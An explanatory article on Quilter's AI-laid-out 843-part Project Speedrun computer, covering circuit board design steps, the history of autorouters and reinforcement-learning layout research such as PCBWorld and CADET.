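# Quilter's 843-part computer and the automation of circuit board layout

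## The computer and the steps in designing a circuit board

Project Speedrun is a small Linux computer with 843 parts on two circuit boards. The Los Angeles company Quilter made it to demonstrate its board design software and announced it on 10 December 2025 in a press release, which I-Connect007 published as *Quilter Unveils World's First Computer Designed by AI* (2025). Nijhawan (2026) covered the project for the engineering site All About Circuits on 14 January, and SlashGear covered it for a more general audience in *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer*. The chipmaker NXP had designed the circuit years earlier. Quilter's software worked on the layout, meaning where the parts sit on the boards and how copper connects them, and people did some of that work too. Quilter and SlashGear were therefore too broad in crediting AI with designing the computer.

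### From requirements to a working board

A printed circuit board is a rigid sheet that holds electronic parts and connects them with layers of copper wiring. Nearly every electronic product contains one. Engineers design boards in programs such as Altium Designer or the open-source KiCad.

A very small board that measures temperature might have a sensor chip with four pins, a four-pin cable connector, and a capacitor (a part with two ends that stores a little electric charge). Its design begins with requirements, such as the supply voltage and the board's maximum size. For Speedrun, Quilter's founder Sergiy Nesterenko wanted a machine that could boot to a desktop, run the Chromium browser and join a Google Meet call, according to Quilter's *Building Firmware for an AI-Laid-out Computer* (2026). The engineer then picks parts that can meet the requirements and lists them in a bill of materials.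 Availability matters as much as performance, and Quilter had to swap a few connectors and drop the Wi-Fi module because they were out of stock.

The next step is the schematic, a diagram that shows which parts a circuit has and which pins connect. Engineers call a set of pins that must be electrically connected a net. The temperature board has ten pins in four nets. The power net joins one pin each on the chip, the capacitor and the connector. The ground net, which carries the current back, joins another pin on each of those parts. The data net and the clock net each run from the chip to the connector. The schematic doesn't show where the parts go on the board, so the same diagram would work for a small board or a large one.

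Layout consists of placement and routing. Placement means deciding where each part sits. The connector goes at the edge, where a cable can reach it, and the capacitor goes right beside the chip's power pin for reasons of speed. Routing means drawing copper paths, called traces, between the pads, which are the metal contacts where the pins attach. Each net needs one fewer connection than it has pads, so the temperature board needs six in all. If a program draws five of them, its routing completion is 83 percent, but the thermometer won't work until someone draws the sixth.

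Suppose the data and clock pins are in one order on the chip and in the opposite order on the connector. If their traces crossed on the same copper layer, they would short the two nets together. Unless there is room to route one trace around the other, one has to go through a via, a plated hole that carries a signal from one copper layer to another, and pass underneath.

The design program then runs a design rule check (DRC), an automatic test that the layout obeys geometric rules such as the minimum gap between traces. Song, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *PCBWorld*, a benchmark for routing software, that any violation blocks fabrication, however good the rest of the board looks. Another check compares the layout with the schematic to catch missing or mistaken connections. A board can pass both checks and still fail to work, because correct geometry and connections do not guarantee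 clean signals or steady power.

After the checks, the design goes to a factory. Fabrication means etching the copper pattern into thin sheets, pressing the sheets together with insulation between them, then drilling and plating the holes. The factory can test the bare board with moving probes that touch pairs of pads to see whether current passes. In assembly, machines place and solder the parts, and cameras or X-rays are used to check for bad joints. The California firm Sierra Circuits did both the fabrication and the assembly for Speedrun.

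Bring-up is the stage when engineers first power and test a new board. NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini Hardware Developer's Guide* (2019) sets out a sequence for the processor in Speedrun: look for misplaced or rotated parts, measure every supply voltage close to the processor, confirm that the supplies come up in the right order, and check that the clocks run. The engineer connects a debugger only after these checks, then tries writing to memory and reading it back. NXP also recommends a power supply that limits the current, so that an undetected short circuit does not destroy the board.

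A fault at this stage usually means a respin, a corrected second version of the board. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2026) explain in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* that hardware engineers dread late faults because each stage builds on the one before it, and they can't patch copper the way programmers patch code. Even on the easier of the two Speedrun boards, Sierra took three days to make the bare board and three more to assemble it. A respin would have taken at least six more days, plus the time to find the mistake.

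### Why layout is more than joining dots

Song and colleagues write the routing problem as a formula. Let ℓ be the total length of the traces, n_via the number of vias and n_drv the number of design rule violations. The task is to minimise

λ_w × ℓ + λ_v × n_via, subject to n_drv = 0,

where the two λ values are weights that the user picks to trade length against vias. In words: break no rules, then use as little copper and as few holes as possible. That is a fair statement of the dot-joining part, and it is already hard when there are thousands of pins. But the formula has no term for whether two signals arrive together, whether a chip gets steady power, or whether a part cracks when the board warms up. A computer board depends on all of these, and NXP's guide puts numbers on most of them.

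The most basic constraint is space. Board makers state their limits as trace/space, the minimum width of a copper trace and the minimum gap between traces, in mils (thousandths of an inch, about 0.025 mm). Finer traces and gaps fit more connections through a crowded spot, but fewer factories can make them. Adding layers also makes room, and NXP recommends at least eight for this processor. Some of those layers must supply power or serve as solid sheets of ground, so they can't carry ordinary signals.

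The ground sheets matter because a fast signal travels along a trace as a wave, which depends on the copper underneath as well as on the trace. The ratio of voltage to current in the wave, called the trace's impedance, depends on the trace's width, its distance from the ground sheet and the insulating material between them. Where the impedance changes abruptly, part of the signal reflects back and interferes with what comes after. NXP therefore asks for 50 ohms on most single traces, with a tolerance of 10 percent. The designer cannot simply thin a trace to fit it through a gap, since that would change its impedance.

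Many fast connections use a differential pair, two traces that carry the same signal with opposite signs. The receiver takes the difference between them, so noise that hits both equally cancels out. Pairs have their own impedance targets, such as 90 ohms for USB and 100 ohms for Ethernet. The two signals must also arrive within one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) of each other. NXP equates 150 picoseconds with about 900 mils of trace, so the two traces can differ in length by about 6 mils, or 0.15 mm, over the whole run.

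Memory has looser timing limits per line but many more lines to match. At full speed, each data line between the processor and its memory carries 3 billion bits a second, or one bit about every 333 picoseconds. The signals in each group of eight lines must arrive within 10 picoseconds of a shared timing signal, which corresponds to about 1.5 mm of trace. Designers meet such limits by length tuning, usually by adding small wiggles to traces that are too short. The wiring inside the chip's package also adds delay, so they must match the total delay rather than the trace lengths on the board. In an example from NXP's layout, the board adds 94.3 picoseconds of delay to one data line and only 76.4 to another in the same group. Their delays inside the package differ by almost exactly the opposite amount, so the totals agree to within a fraction of a picosecond.

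The processor's main cores can draw 2.2 amperes at as little as 0.85 volts, and NXP allows the copper leading to them to lose at most 2 percent of that voltage, or 17 millivolts. By Ohm's law, the whole path must then have a resistance below 7.7 thousandths of an ohm. A thin trace has far more resistance than that, so designers fill broad areas with copper instead, which leaves less room for signal traces.

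Wide copper alone does not handle sudden changes in current. A chip's demand for current can jump in billionths of a second, and the inductance of a long path, its opposition to rapid changes in current, delays the supply's response. So designers put bypass capacitors between power and ground, close to the chip, as small local stores of charge. NXP calls for them to be less than 50 mils, about 1.3 mm, from the vias that bring power to the processor. The capacitor on the temperature board sits beside the chip for the same reason. If it were moved to the far end of the board, it would still connect the same two nets and the schematic would not change, but it would do its job badly or hardly at all.

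A fast signal also induces a faint copy of itself in neighbouring traces, an effect called crosstalk. To limit it, NXP asks for a gap of at least twice the trace width between the fast memory lines. Texas Instruments (2023) advises against routing signals on two adjacent layers, because traces that run parallel there pick up crosstalk even over a very short distance. Switching power converters are electrically noisy, so they belong well away from sensitive analogue parts such as audio circuits.

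Designers must also plan for mechanical problems that don't appear in the circuit diagram. The design software company Altium describes a module that has a related NXP processor and screws into an aluminium case. The aluminium and the board expand by different amounts when heated, so the board warps, mostly near the screws. Large ceramic capacitors can crack there, and a cracked one often fails as a short circuit, so Altium's designer kept them at least 3.5 mm from the mounting holes. The designer also ran a ring of grounded copper around the edge of the board to hold in radio interference, which made the usable area about 2 mm smaller in each direction.

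### The machine itself

Quilter's *Project Speedrun* gives most of the specification:

| Feature | Speedrun computer |
|---|---|
| Processor | NXP i.MX 8M Mini, four Arm Cortex-A53 cores at 1.8 GHz |
| Memory | 2 GB LPDDR4 (a low-power type common in phones) |
| Storage | 32 GB eMMC (flash storage soldered to the board) |
| Network | Ethernet, up to 1 gigabit per second |
| Video | HDMI |
| USB | USB 2.0 |
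| Expansion | M.2 slot |
| Parts and pins | 843 parts, 5,141 pins |
| Copper layers | Eight |
| Trace/space | 2 mil on the smaller board, 3.5 mil on the larger |

The computer is slow compared with a laptop. Its specifications are nearly identical to those of a kit that NXP already sells for $543.20. NXP's *Evaluation Kit for the i.MX 8M Mini Applications Processor* lists the same processor, amount of memory, audio converter and M.2 connector. NXP publishes the kit's schematic and layout as a reference design for customers who want to build on the chip, and Quilter used the schematic. The HDMI output also follows the kit, where it comes through a small adapter card that plugs into a non-HDMI display connector.

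The split into two boards also comes from NXP. NXP's *Evaluation Kit Based on i.MX 8M Mini Applications Processors* describes a compact compute module that plugs into a base board. Quilter calls these the system-on-module (SOM), which holds the processor, memory and storage, and the baseboard, which holds the connectors. Only the parts around the processor need very fine copper, so only the small board needs the slower, more demanding manufacturing process, and almost any factory can make the large one. A company can also reuse the module and design a new baseboard for each product.

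The two boards are very unequal in difficulty. Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the software placed a little over 500 parts and routed about 2,000 pins on the baseboard. The SOM therefore probably has more than half of all the pins on fewer than 350 parts. Quilter (2025) called the SOM "a much more difficult challenge" and spent most of the project's development time on it.

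Much of the difficulty is in routing signals out from under the processor, through short routes that engineers call the fanout. The chip is 14 mm square, with contacts in a grid on its underside, 0.5 mm (just under 20 mils) apart. The smallest via in NXP's guide has a ring of copper 16 mils across, so two vias at neighbouring contacts leave less than 4 mils between them. A trace at the 3.2 mils that NXP specifies needs 9.6 mils, for its own width and a gap on either side, so it can't fit. The designer has to arrange the vias to leave lanes open for the contacts further in. A 2-mil trace needs only 6 mils, which opens more lanes and helps explain why Quilter used finer copper on the SOM than NXP had.

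The memory chip has 200 contacts and is about 5 mm from the processor, and all the timing, impedance and crosstalk rules for memory apply in that small area. NXP expects the people who lay it out to have experience with memory at this speed, and recommends that they simulate the signals before ordering boards. It advises those who cannot run simulations to copy the memory layout from the evaluation kit, including the layer structure.

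## Automatic routers before Quilter and why engineers distrusted them

Autorouters, the programs that draw a board's connections, are decades older than Quilter. Many build on a method from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Lee (1961), in *An Algorithm for Path Connections and Its Applications*, asked whether a computer could efficiently find paths for wiring diagrams and similar problems.

### One net at a time

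Lee's method divides the board into square cells, each big enough for one trace and the gap beside it. In an example with a single copper layer, five cells wide and five high, the data net has one pad at the left edge (the start) and another at the right edge (the target). The clock net's two pads and a mounting hole occupy cells in the middle column that the data trace can't use.

The program writes 1 in every free cell that shares a side with the start, then 2 in every free neighbour of those cells, and so on outwards like a wave:

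| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | clock | | |
| Row 2 | start | 1 | hole | 5 | target |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 4 | 2 | 3 | clock | 5 | |
| Row 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |

On the sixth step the wave reaches the target. The program then walks back to the start, moving each time to a neighbouring cell with the next lower number (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). It draws the trace along those cells and marks them as occupied. Jiang writes in lecture slides on routing that the method is guaranteed to find a path if one exists, and that no other path will be shorter.

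Now the clock net needs a trace. Every six-step path for the data net runs from the left edge to the right edge through column C in row 3, cutting the layer in two. One clock pad is above the cut and the other is below it. A wave from the upper pad fills the few free cells there and stops, so the program can't route the clock net, although the layer has room for both nets. If the program had started with the clock net, it would have found a five-step path around the hole, and the data net could then have gone along the bottom in ten steps.

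So the guarantees hold for each net but not for the whole board. Trying every routing order is impractical, since even 20 nets have more than two billion billion possible orders.

One answer is rip-up-and-reroute. When a net fails, the program deletes a trace in the way, routes the failed net, and then finds a new path for the deleted trace. That solves the small example, but on a crowded board the new path may block a third net, whose new path blocks a fourth. McMurchie and Ebeling pointed out in their 1995 paper *PathFinder* that success still depends on which nets the program removes and the order in which it reroutes them.

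Their alternative, negotiated congestion, lets traces overlap at first and then gradually raises the price of sharing. They wrote it for FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring the customer configures after manufacture. In every round the program reroutes each net along its cheapest path, and the cost of using a spot n is

c_n = (b_n + h_n) × p_n

Here b_n is the spot's basic cost, and p_n rises with the number of other nets using the spot now. The term h_n is a permanent record of past crowding, and it rises a little in every round in which nets share the spot. The program stops when no two nets share a spot.

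McMurchie and Ebeling use an example with three nets and three gaps to show why the record matters. Net 1 can go through the left gap at a cost of 4 or the middle one at 2. Net 2 can go through the middle gap at 4 or the right one at 2. Net 3 has to use the right gap. At first, nets 2 and 3 collide on the right. The only solution is to move net 1 to the left and net 2 to the middle, but net 1 isn't involved in any collision, so a rip-up program is unlikely to move it. As the cost of the right gap rises, it eventually exceeds the cost of the middle one for net 2, which moves to the middle and collides with net 1. The same process then pushes net 1 to the left. The cost has to rise slowly, because a sudden jump can force nets onto high-cost detours and make the routing order matter again.

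The idea later moved from chips to boards. In *A Negotiated Congestion based Router for Simultaneous Escape Routing*, Ma, Yan and Wong applied it to the fanout of dense board components. They said nobody had reported doing this before.

### What the method leaves out

All of this concerns routing, which starts after the parts are in place. If they are badly placed, no order of routing the nets will help. The manual for Altium's Situs autorouter, *Automated Board Layout using the Situs Topological Autorouter*, calls placement the biggest influence on routing performance. Quilter's *The PCB Autorouter Was the Right Idea* (2026) adds that nobody can properly judge a placement without trying to route it. A program that treats placement as finished therefore can't use a failed route to improve the placement.

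Automatic routers handle signal timing only partly. PathFinder has a second formula that gives the slowest connections more direct routes, and on one FPGA design its results were on average only 4.5 percent slower than the best the placement allowed. But length tuning can require a longer trace, and a search for the lowest-penalty path won't lengthen a trace on purpose. Altium tells engineers to route differential pairs by hand and lock them before starting Situs, which would otherwise very likely change them and spoil the signals.

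A basic router treats a power net as one more set of pads to join. It doesn't calculate how much voltage the copper will lose on the way to the processor, and engineers usually add the broad copper areas themselves after routing. The router accounts for interference only by keeping a minimum gap between traces. Two traces that run side by side for 5 cm at that gap meet the rule, as do two that pass each other once, but the first pair will have far more crosstalk.

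Routers also had no access to plans that engineers didn't write down. Pfeil (2014), drawing on decades of work on routers at companies including Cadence and Mentor Graphics, explained in *PCB Routing* that designers imagine the flow of the traces while they place the parts. An engineer might leave an empty lane for the memory traces without marking it in any file, and the router could then fill it with the wiring for a status light.

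Because of these omissions, a layout can pass DRC and still fail. Suppose a router runs a trace carrying a fast signal across a slot in the ground sheet below. The check finds nothing wrong, because the trace has the right width and is far enough from its neighbours. But the signal's return current, which flows through the ground sheet right under the trace, has to detour around the slot. The outgoing and returning currents then enclose a larger loop, which radiates interference and picks it up. The impedance also changes at the slot, so part of the signal reflects. Quilter (2026) lists other faults of this kind in a comparison with Altium's router, such as stubs, the short dead-end branches that unnecessary vias can leave on a trace. Quilter sells a rival product, but these faults follow from ordinary physics.

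### The products and their reputation

Pfeil first used a commercial router in 1978 and found it "pretty useless". It added too many vias, its traces meandered, and cleaning up often took longer than routing by hand. The computer's 64 kilobytes of memory forced a coarse grid. A grid of 1-mil cells on a board 100 mm square has about 15.5 million cells per layer. According to lecture notes from Seoul National University, Lee's method stores two bits per cell, and its search time grows with the square of the connection's length. One layer would therefore need almost 4 megabytes, about 60 times what that computer had. I-Connect007's column *Why Autorouters Don't Work* describes an early router that was left running on a MicroVAX over a weekend and had half finished the board by Monday.

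Shape-based routers replaced the grid with shapes that record the true sizes of pads and traces, so memory use depends on the number of objects rather than the fineness of the cells. Cooper & Chyan Technology launched the best known of these routers, Specctra, in 1989. It could push existing traces aside to make room for new ones. Cadence bought the company in 1997 for roughly $400 million, according to Quilter.

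NeuroRoute came out in 1995 and needed a Pentium-class computer, according to an interview about Quilter in I-Connect007 Magazine (2026). Its developers trained a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers to fit examples, to imitate boards that people had routed. Design007 Magazine (2018) judged that it did "a pretty decent job" on designs typical of the early 1990s, with two to four layers, 15-mil traces and gaps, and chip pins 1 mm apart. Speedrun's smaller board is much finer than those designs. NeuroRoute could not adapt to the finer pins and the grids of contacts under chips that became common in the early 2000s. It had few training boards, and the lack of new ones made the network hard to update. Semiconductor Engineering's *Neurocad Inc* records that OrCAD bought rights to the source code in 1996, and that its rival Protel then bought the whole company. Protel later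 became Altium, and NeuroRoute became the base of Situs. Commercial board layout had therefore used neural networks for about thirty years when Quilter announced Speedrun.

None of these products won designers over. During the 1990s developers tried to make routers imitate manual work more closely, with angled traces and fewer vias, but Pfeil says that completion rates fell as a result and that only a few specialists mastered the setup. By 2014 engineers could buy a T-shirt that read "never trust the autorouter". In *Planning Your Best Route*, Shaughnessy (2025) recalls meeting about 25 designers in 26 years of covering the industry who admitted to using autorouters regularly. This is a journalist's recollection, not a survey, but software vendors made similar criticisms. Altium's *ActiveRoute* says that autorouters are "generally regarded as inadequate". It says they miss constraints that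 designers apply by instinct, and that both setup and cleanup can take longer than routing by hand. Altium had a reason to be frank, since it was promoting a more interactive tool.

One of the top five complaints in Shaughnessy's list was that autorouted boards are ugly. Designers expect neat traces at 45-degree angles, mostly by convention, since a trace at an odd angle usually works just as well. But a reviewer may reject a board for its looks before checking whether it works.

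### The case for autorouters

Some engineers put much of the blame on users. Ben Jordan, who then worked for Altium and later joined Quilter, argued in Hackaday's *Trusting the Autorouter Hack Chat Transcript* (2018) that people run the autorouter with poor design rules, or with so many that hardly any route is legal, and then blame the software. A modern router penalizes vias, detours and the removal of other traces, and its results depend heavily on the size of those penalties. Jordan would route power supplies and sensitive signals by hand, and use the router for at least part of any board with more than a few hundred connections, mostly for slow or repetitive digital signals. The I-Connect007 columnist likewise blamed designers' mindset and the weak routers in entry-level tools.

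Some evidence for this view comes from one user's experience with one design. *Adventures in Autorouting* (2017), a hands-on comparison, tested a router that came free with the design program DipTrace. That router saved many hours compared with manual routing and probably gave a better result, though another router, TopoR, had done better still.

The two camps disagree less than the T-shirt implies. Jordan accepted that most professionals had good reasons for their distrust, and Quilter accepts that autorouters are useful on simple boards and for connections that aren't critical. An autorouter is worth using on a given board if setup, routing and cleanup together take less time than routing by hand. Careful constraints make that more likely, but somebody has to write them, and I-Connect007's *The Metamorphosis of the PCB Router* observes that the result depends directly on that person's skill.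 On a dense computer board, writing down everything an expert knows can be most of the work.

### OrthoRoute and the classical method in 2026

The old algorithms have benefited from new hardware. Brian Benchoff needed to route a backplane, a board that joins other boards together, with 16 connectors of 1,100 pins each and 8,192 connections. Halfacree reports in *Brian Benchoff's OrthoRoute Gives KiCad GPU-Accelerated Autorouting Powers for Hefty Designs* that the open-source router FreeRouting completed 4 percent of the job in seven hours. At a steady pace the whole board would have taken 175 hours, but Benchoff expected the job to take at least a month and the result probably not to work.

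So Benchoff wrote OrthoRoute, a free add-on for KiCad that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. All the parts go on the top layer. The layers below hold a lattice of possible traces, horizontal on one layer and vertical on the next, and the PathFinder algorithm selects which pieces to use and where to join them with vias. The lattice for a 200 mm square board with 32 layers has 8 million points. The program finished routing the backplane in 41 hours on a rented GPU, using 44,233 vias.

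The GPU speeds up the search for each path but does not remove the dependence between nets. Benchoff explains that the GPU can process the cells at the front of Lee's wave all at once, but each finished trace changes the space left for the next. OrthoRoute therefore still routes its nets one after another and uses PathFinder's congestion penalties to resolve conflicts. The project's page, *OrthoRoute*, listed differential pairs and better support for chips with grids of contacts as still in development. Speedrun's processor board needs both. Papp (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Autorouter Handles Monstrous PCB Designs*, repeats Benchoff's warning that the program is useful to a handful of people at best. OrthoRoute shows how far the classical method can go when a board is very large and the job is mostly connecting points.

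### Why companies still wanted automation

Manual layout is slow. According to VentureBeat's report on Speedrun, it takes four to eight weeks for a moderately complex board and three months or more for a computer or car electronics. Professional designers quoted Quilter 428 hours for Speedrun. I-Connect007's column on the router's metamorphosis estimates that routing alone can take up to 30 percent of a designer's time on a complex board. During layout, the firmware team has no hardware to run its code on, and the test engineers can't start looking for faults.

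When a board fails, much of this delay recurs. According to Quilter's research, reported by VentureBeat, only about 10 percent of first board revisions work correctly. Quilter benefits from a low figure, and it's unclear how serious a fault had to be for a board to count as a failure. Some faults come from the schematic, and faster layout wouldn't prevent those, but it would shorten the respin.

Quilter's founder, Sergiy Nesterenko, argued in Electronic Design's *The U.S. is Reshoring Chips* (2026) that the United States is bringing back chip factories but is still short of board designers. When designers are scarce, companies tend to put production boards first, and test fixtures and evaluation boards can wait in long queues. Quilter chose these lower-priority boards as its first market because their owners cared more about getting them quickly than about extreme complexity.

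## How Quilter's software learns to lay out boards, 2019 to 2025

Sergiy Nesterenko laid out his first circuit board at SpaceX, to connect a switch from the Falcon 9 rocket's power system to test equipment. In early 2024 he told MacroFab's electronics podcast, *Circuit Break*, that he had opened Altium, wondered why a computer wasn't doing this job, and learned why when he tried the autorouter. He laid out that board by hand, and later more than 100 others. The trade magazine PCD&F dates Quilter's founding to 2019.

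Nesterenko's biggest complaint about autorouters was that somebody had to review every trace, which could be as hard as drawing them. He wanted a compiler for circuit boards. A software compiler turns the code people write into instructions for a processor, and programmers almost never read those instructions. To meet that standard, a layout program would have to connect every pin and produce layouts so electrically sound that nobody had a reason to check them. Nesterenko said in 2024 that Quilter had not yet met it.

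Quilter funded this work with venture capital. Benchmark led a $10 million round, according to Joshi's *Designing Printed Circuit Boards With AI*, and Index Ventures led a $25 million round, which Quilter (2025) announced in October 2025. The company had about two dozen people at the time, according to Index Ventures' *A New Era for Electronics Design* (2025). VentureBeat reported that Quilter had raised more than $40 million in total and that Tony Fadell, who led development of the iPod at Apple, was an investor and adviser.

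Quilter built a harder test board each year from 2023 to 2025, according to its *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025). In 2023 it recreated the Arduino Uno, a simple controller board popular with hobbyists. In 2024 it made a board that exchanged data with 32 accelerometers (motion sensors) at once. In 2025 it built the 843-part computer.

### Layout as a game with a score

Quilter trains its software by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores. Engineers have to define a state, a set of actions and a reward. In board layout, the state is the partly finished board: its outline, the parts already on it, the copper laid so far and the nets still to connect. An action places a part or routes a trace. The reward depends on whether a factory could make the board and whether the board passes electrical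 and thermal checks.

A neural network takes in the state and gives each available action a probability. At first its choices are close to random. Training makes actions that led to high-scoring boards more likely and those that led to bad ones less likely. Nesterenko compares the trained network to a memory that can interpolate. It can't work through every possible layout, but it can make a reasonable choice on a new board because it was trained on millions of others.

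Quilter has not published its reward. The following one is invented, and serves only to illustrate the idea on the small temperature board from the first section:

R = 100 × c − 20 × v − 2 × d − n − 0.1 × ℓ

Here c is the share of connections completed, v the number of design rule violations, d the distance in millimetres from the capacitor to the chip's power pin, n the number of vias, and ℓ the total trace length in millimetres. In layout A, the capacitor is next to the chip and the other traces have to go around it. In layout B, the capacitor is near the connector.

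| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections completed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Design rule violations | 0 | 0 |
| Capacitor to power pin | 1 mm | 15 mm |
| Vias | 2 | 1 |
| Trace length | 60 mm | 45 mm |
| Score | 90 | 64.5 |

Layout A scores much higher. But if the engineer who wrote the formula had forgotten to include the capacitor, A would score 92 and B 94.5. Training would then keep raising the network's scores while steering it towards B, where the capacitor is too far from the chip to steady its power supply.

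### From single decisions to a list of boards

In 2024, Quilter's network made the high-level decisions, such as roughly where a part should go, while conventional code detected collisions and found paths for traces. Nesterenko likened this to a senior engineer guiding a junior one. He said that a single network that read a schematic and produced a finished layout had "no chance" of working yet, but he expected the network to take over more of the conventional code's work with time.

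The user uploads a finished schematic and a board file with the outline and any parts whose position is fixed, such as connectors. A cluster of processors then generates many layouts in parallel. In early 2024 a user typically saw 50 to 70 of them. Quilter's *The First RL Engine for PCB Layout* now promises dozens or hundreds per job.

These candidates can differ in layer structure and assumed factory limits, as well as in placement and routing. An engineer can specify that a net needs an impedance of 50 ohms, and the software calculates the trace width for each layer structure. With a conventional router, the engineer usually fixes the layers first and enters the widths as rules.

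Quilter ranks the candidates by routing completion, design rule violations, its own physics checks, how well they suit real factories, and how few layers and vias and how little copper they use. Its documentation describes a layout that doesn't fully route as a failure. Most boards go through two to five cycles of review and resubmission before the engineer is satisfied, according to Quilter's *Physics-Driven AI for PCB Layout Automation*.

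Quilter also calls its software the first reinforcement learning engine for board layout, which is doubtful. InstaDeep was already offering DeepPCB, an automated board design platform, when its chief executive discussed it in TWIML AI's *Automating Electronic Circuit Design with Deep RL with Karim Beguir* (2020).

### PCBWorld, an open version of the method

Quilter's training is closed to outsiders, but they can inspect PCBWorld, which Song and colleagues at LG AI Research released in July 2026. It covers only routing, with the parts already in place. The state is an exact list of the board's pads, traces, vias and rules. The six actions are to select a net, start a route, extend it to a chosen point, extend it and add a via, let KiCad finish the connection, and release the net. KiCad provides a limited set of points to choose from and draws the copper, either going around obstacles or pushing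 other traces aside.

The score of a board in state s is

Φ(s) = −(f_drv(s) + λ_w × ℓ(s) + λ_v × n_via(s))

This is the routing formula from the first section, except that a penalty, f_drv, replaces the ban on design rule violations. The penalty outweighs the terms for length and vias and rises most steeply at the first violation. A program that hasn't found a layout without violations can therefore still learn which of its boards are better than others.

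If the score came only at the end, training would have little to show which of a hundred actions had spoiled the board. So the team rewards each action with the change it makes:

r_t = Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

Over a whole board, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel. The extra feedback therefore doesn't change which finished board is best, but it did help training. On medium-sized boards, the policy (the trained network) produced a clean result 45 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a policy that received only the final reward.

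The policy's layouts also changed with the weights. As the team raised the via penalty from 0 to 0.1, the average number of vias per board fell from 4.06 to 2.27.

The team trained the policy on 10,000 synthetic boards with 8 to 21 pads each and then tested it on real open-source boards it had never met. A board counted as clean only if every connection was complete and there were no violations. The learned policy and FreeRouting, the classical open-source router, each had five attempts per board:

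| | 99 small boards (6 to 31 pads) | 10 medium boards (31 to 100 pads) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 86% clean | 45% clean |
| FreeRouting | 80% clean | 78% clean |

Ten boards is a small sample, but the same team's later test on 141 medium-sized boards found a similar gap. In the July comparison, the learned policy beat the two other rule-based routers, OrthoRoute and KiCadRoutingTools, on both sets of boards. Only FreeRouting did better than the policy, and it did so only on the medium boards.

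A side experiment in PCBWorld supports Quilter's division of labour. Two earlier learned routers moved each trace one grid cell at a time, and their performance collapsed on grids of 100 or 200 cells a side. A board 100 mm wide has almost 4,000 cells a side at a spacing of 1 mil. PCBWorld's policy chooses where a segment should end and leaves the cells in between to KiCad. It stayed near-perfect on grids of up to 500 cells a side.

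All of this is far smaller than Speedrun, which has 5,141 pins and eight copper layers, and Quilter's software also places the components. If its results are what they appear to be, it is well ahead of the published research on learned routers. The explanation might be a better network, more help from conventional code, or more guidance from the engineers who set up the job. Testing Quilter's software and the research routers on the same boards could narrow down the explanation. PCBWorld includes 292 larger real boards, with up to 2,103 pads and eight layers, and it scores any finished KiCad file, however it was made. Quilter accepts KiCad files, but the team did not include it among the routers they compared.

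### The case against learning from human boards

Quilter chose not to train its software on boards designed by people, the approach NeuroRoute's developers took in the 1990s. Nesterenko gave VentureBeat three reasons: people make frequent mistakes, large companies keep the best designs private, and a program that imitates people can't outperform them.

The first reason is fair but limited, because a company could choose to train only on boards that had worked. The second is strong. Song and colleagues also say that companies rarely release routed boards and that public collections hold only about a thousand each. Even a finished board doesn't record the order in which the designer worked. Thousands of sequences could have produced the same copper layout, and a program that acts step by step needs to learn the sequence.

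The third reason applies only when a program learns by imitation alone. A program can also start by imitating and then improve through reinforcement learning, which mattered a lot in *CADET* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up to PCBWorld. To get examples without human designers, the team wrote a program that builds boards and their solutions together. It adds one pad at a time and keeps the pad only if a search can connect it without breaking a rule, so nearly every board comes with a complete, replayable solution. The team made 100,000 boards this way, using statistics from 142 real boards to keep the sizes and densities realistic.

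On 141 other real boards, with one attempt each, the results were:

| Method | Clean boards |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 38.0% |
| Imitation alone | 43.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% |
| FreeRouting | 65.6% |

So by late 2026 a published learned router had caught up with FreeRouting on boards of this size, and it took a third of the time. But it completed a smaller share of all connections, 91.7 percent against 96.8, and used more than twice as many vias. With three attempts per board, it fully routed 79.8 percent of boards. If its failures were random, that figure should have been about 96 percent, so it must fail on some boards nearly every time.

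A search program produced these examples, so they don't contradict Quilter's decision to avoid boards designed by people. But they suggest that it is hard to begin by learning from reward alone. Quilter's documentation says that it "primarily" uses self-play, which leaves it unclear whether the company starts from examples of some other kind.

Quilter says in its marketing that its models never train on human-designed boards, and in its documentation that they never train on paying customers' designs. But its free-tier terms allow it to train on users' uploads and on synthetic data made from them. The terms don't prove that Quilter has done so.

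### Where the comparison with Go breaks down

Quilter compares its method to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. VentureBeat's comparison with AlphaZero is closer, since AlphaZero learned only by playing itself, while AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player, and Nesterenko hopes Quilter's software will likewise eventually design better boards than humans have ever tried to make.

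The rules of Go determine the winner exactly and with almost no computation, so a program that gets better at winning in training is better at Go. Circuit boards have no equivalent test. A layout program learns to satisfy a score, and whether its boards work depends on how well that score captures the physics. The temperature board with the forgotten capacitor is a small example of this problem.

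"Self-play" is also a loose term here, because board layout has no opponent. In Go, the opponent improves along with the program and keeps exposing its weaknesses. In layout, somebody has to supply harder boards and better checks instead.

Nesterenko told the podcast a story that illustrates the danger, though he meant it as inspiration. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best of many random designs, to configure an FPGA. The winning design gave the right answers, but it stopped working when the researchers switched off parts with no logical link to the output, and it failed on a different FPGA. It relied on stray electrical coupling inside one particular chip. A strong optimiser can exploit the errors of an approximate simulator in the same way, so its layout may score well but fail on the bench.

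### How much physics is in the score

Quilter's first physics solver handled Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without approximation. A single query took five to six minutes even on a small board. One query on each of a million training boards would take one computer more than nine years, and Nesterenko expected a complete review of a board to need a thousand checks or more. By early 2024 he considered starting with the most accurate physics a mistake and had paused work on the solver. At that time, the product let users set only one kind of electrical constraint, the current or trace width for power nets.

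The planned replacement was a quasi-static approximation, which treats the fields as if they adjusted instantly across the board. It takes much less computation, and it works when the board's features are small compared with the wavelength of the signals. The approximation becomes less accurate as the frequency rises, because the wavelength shrinks.

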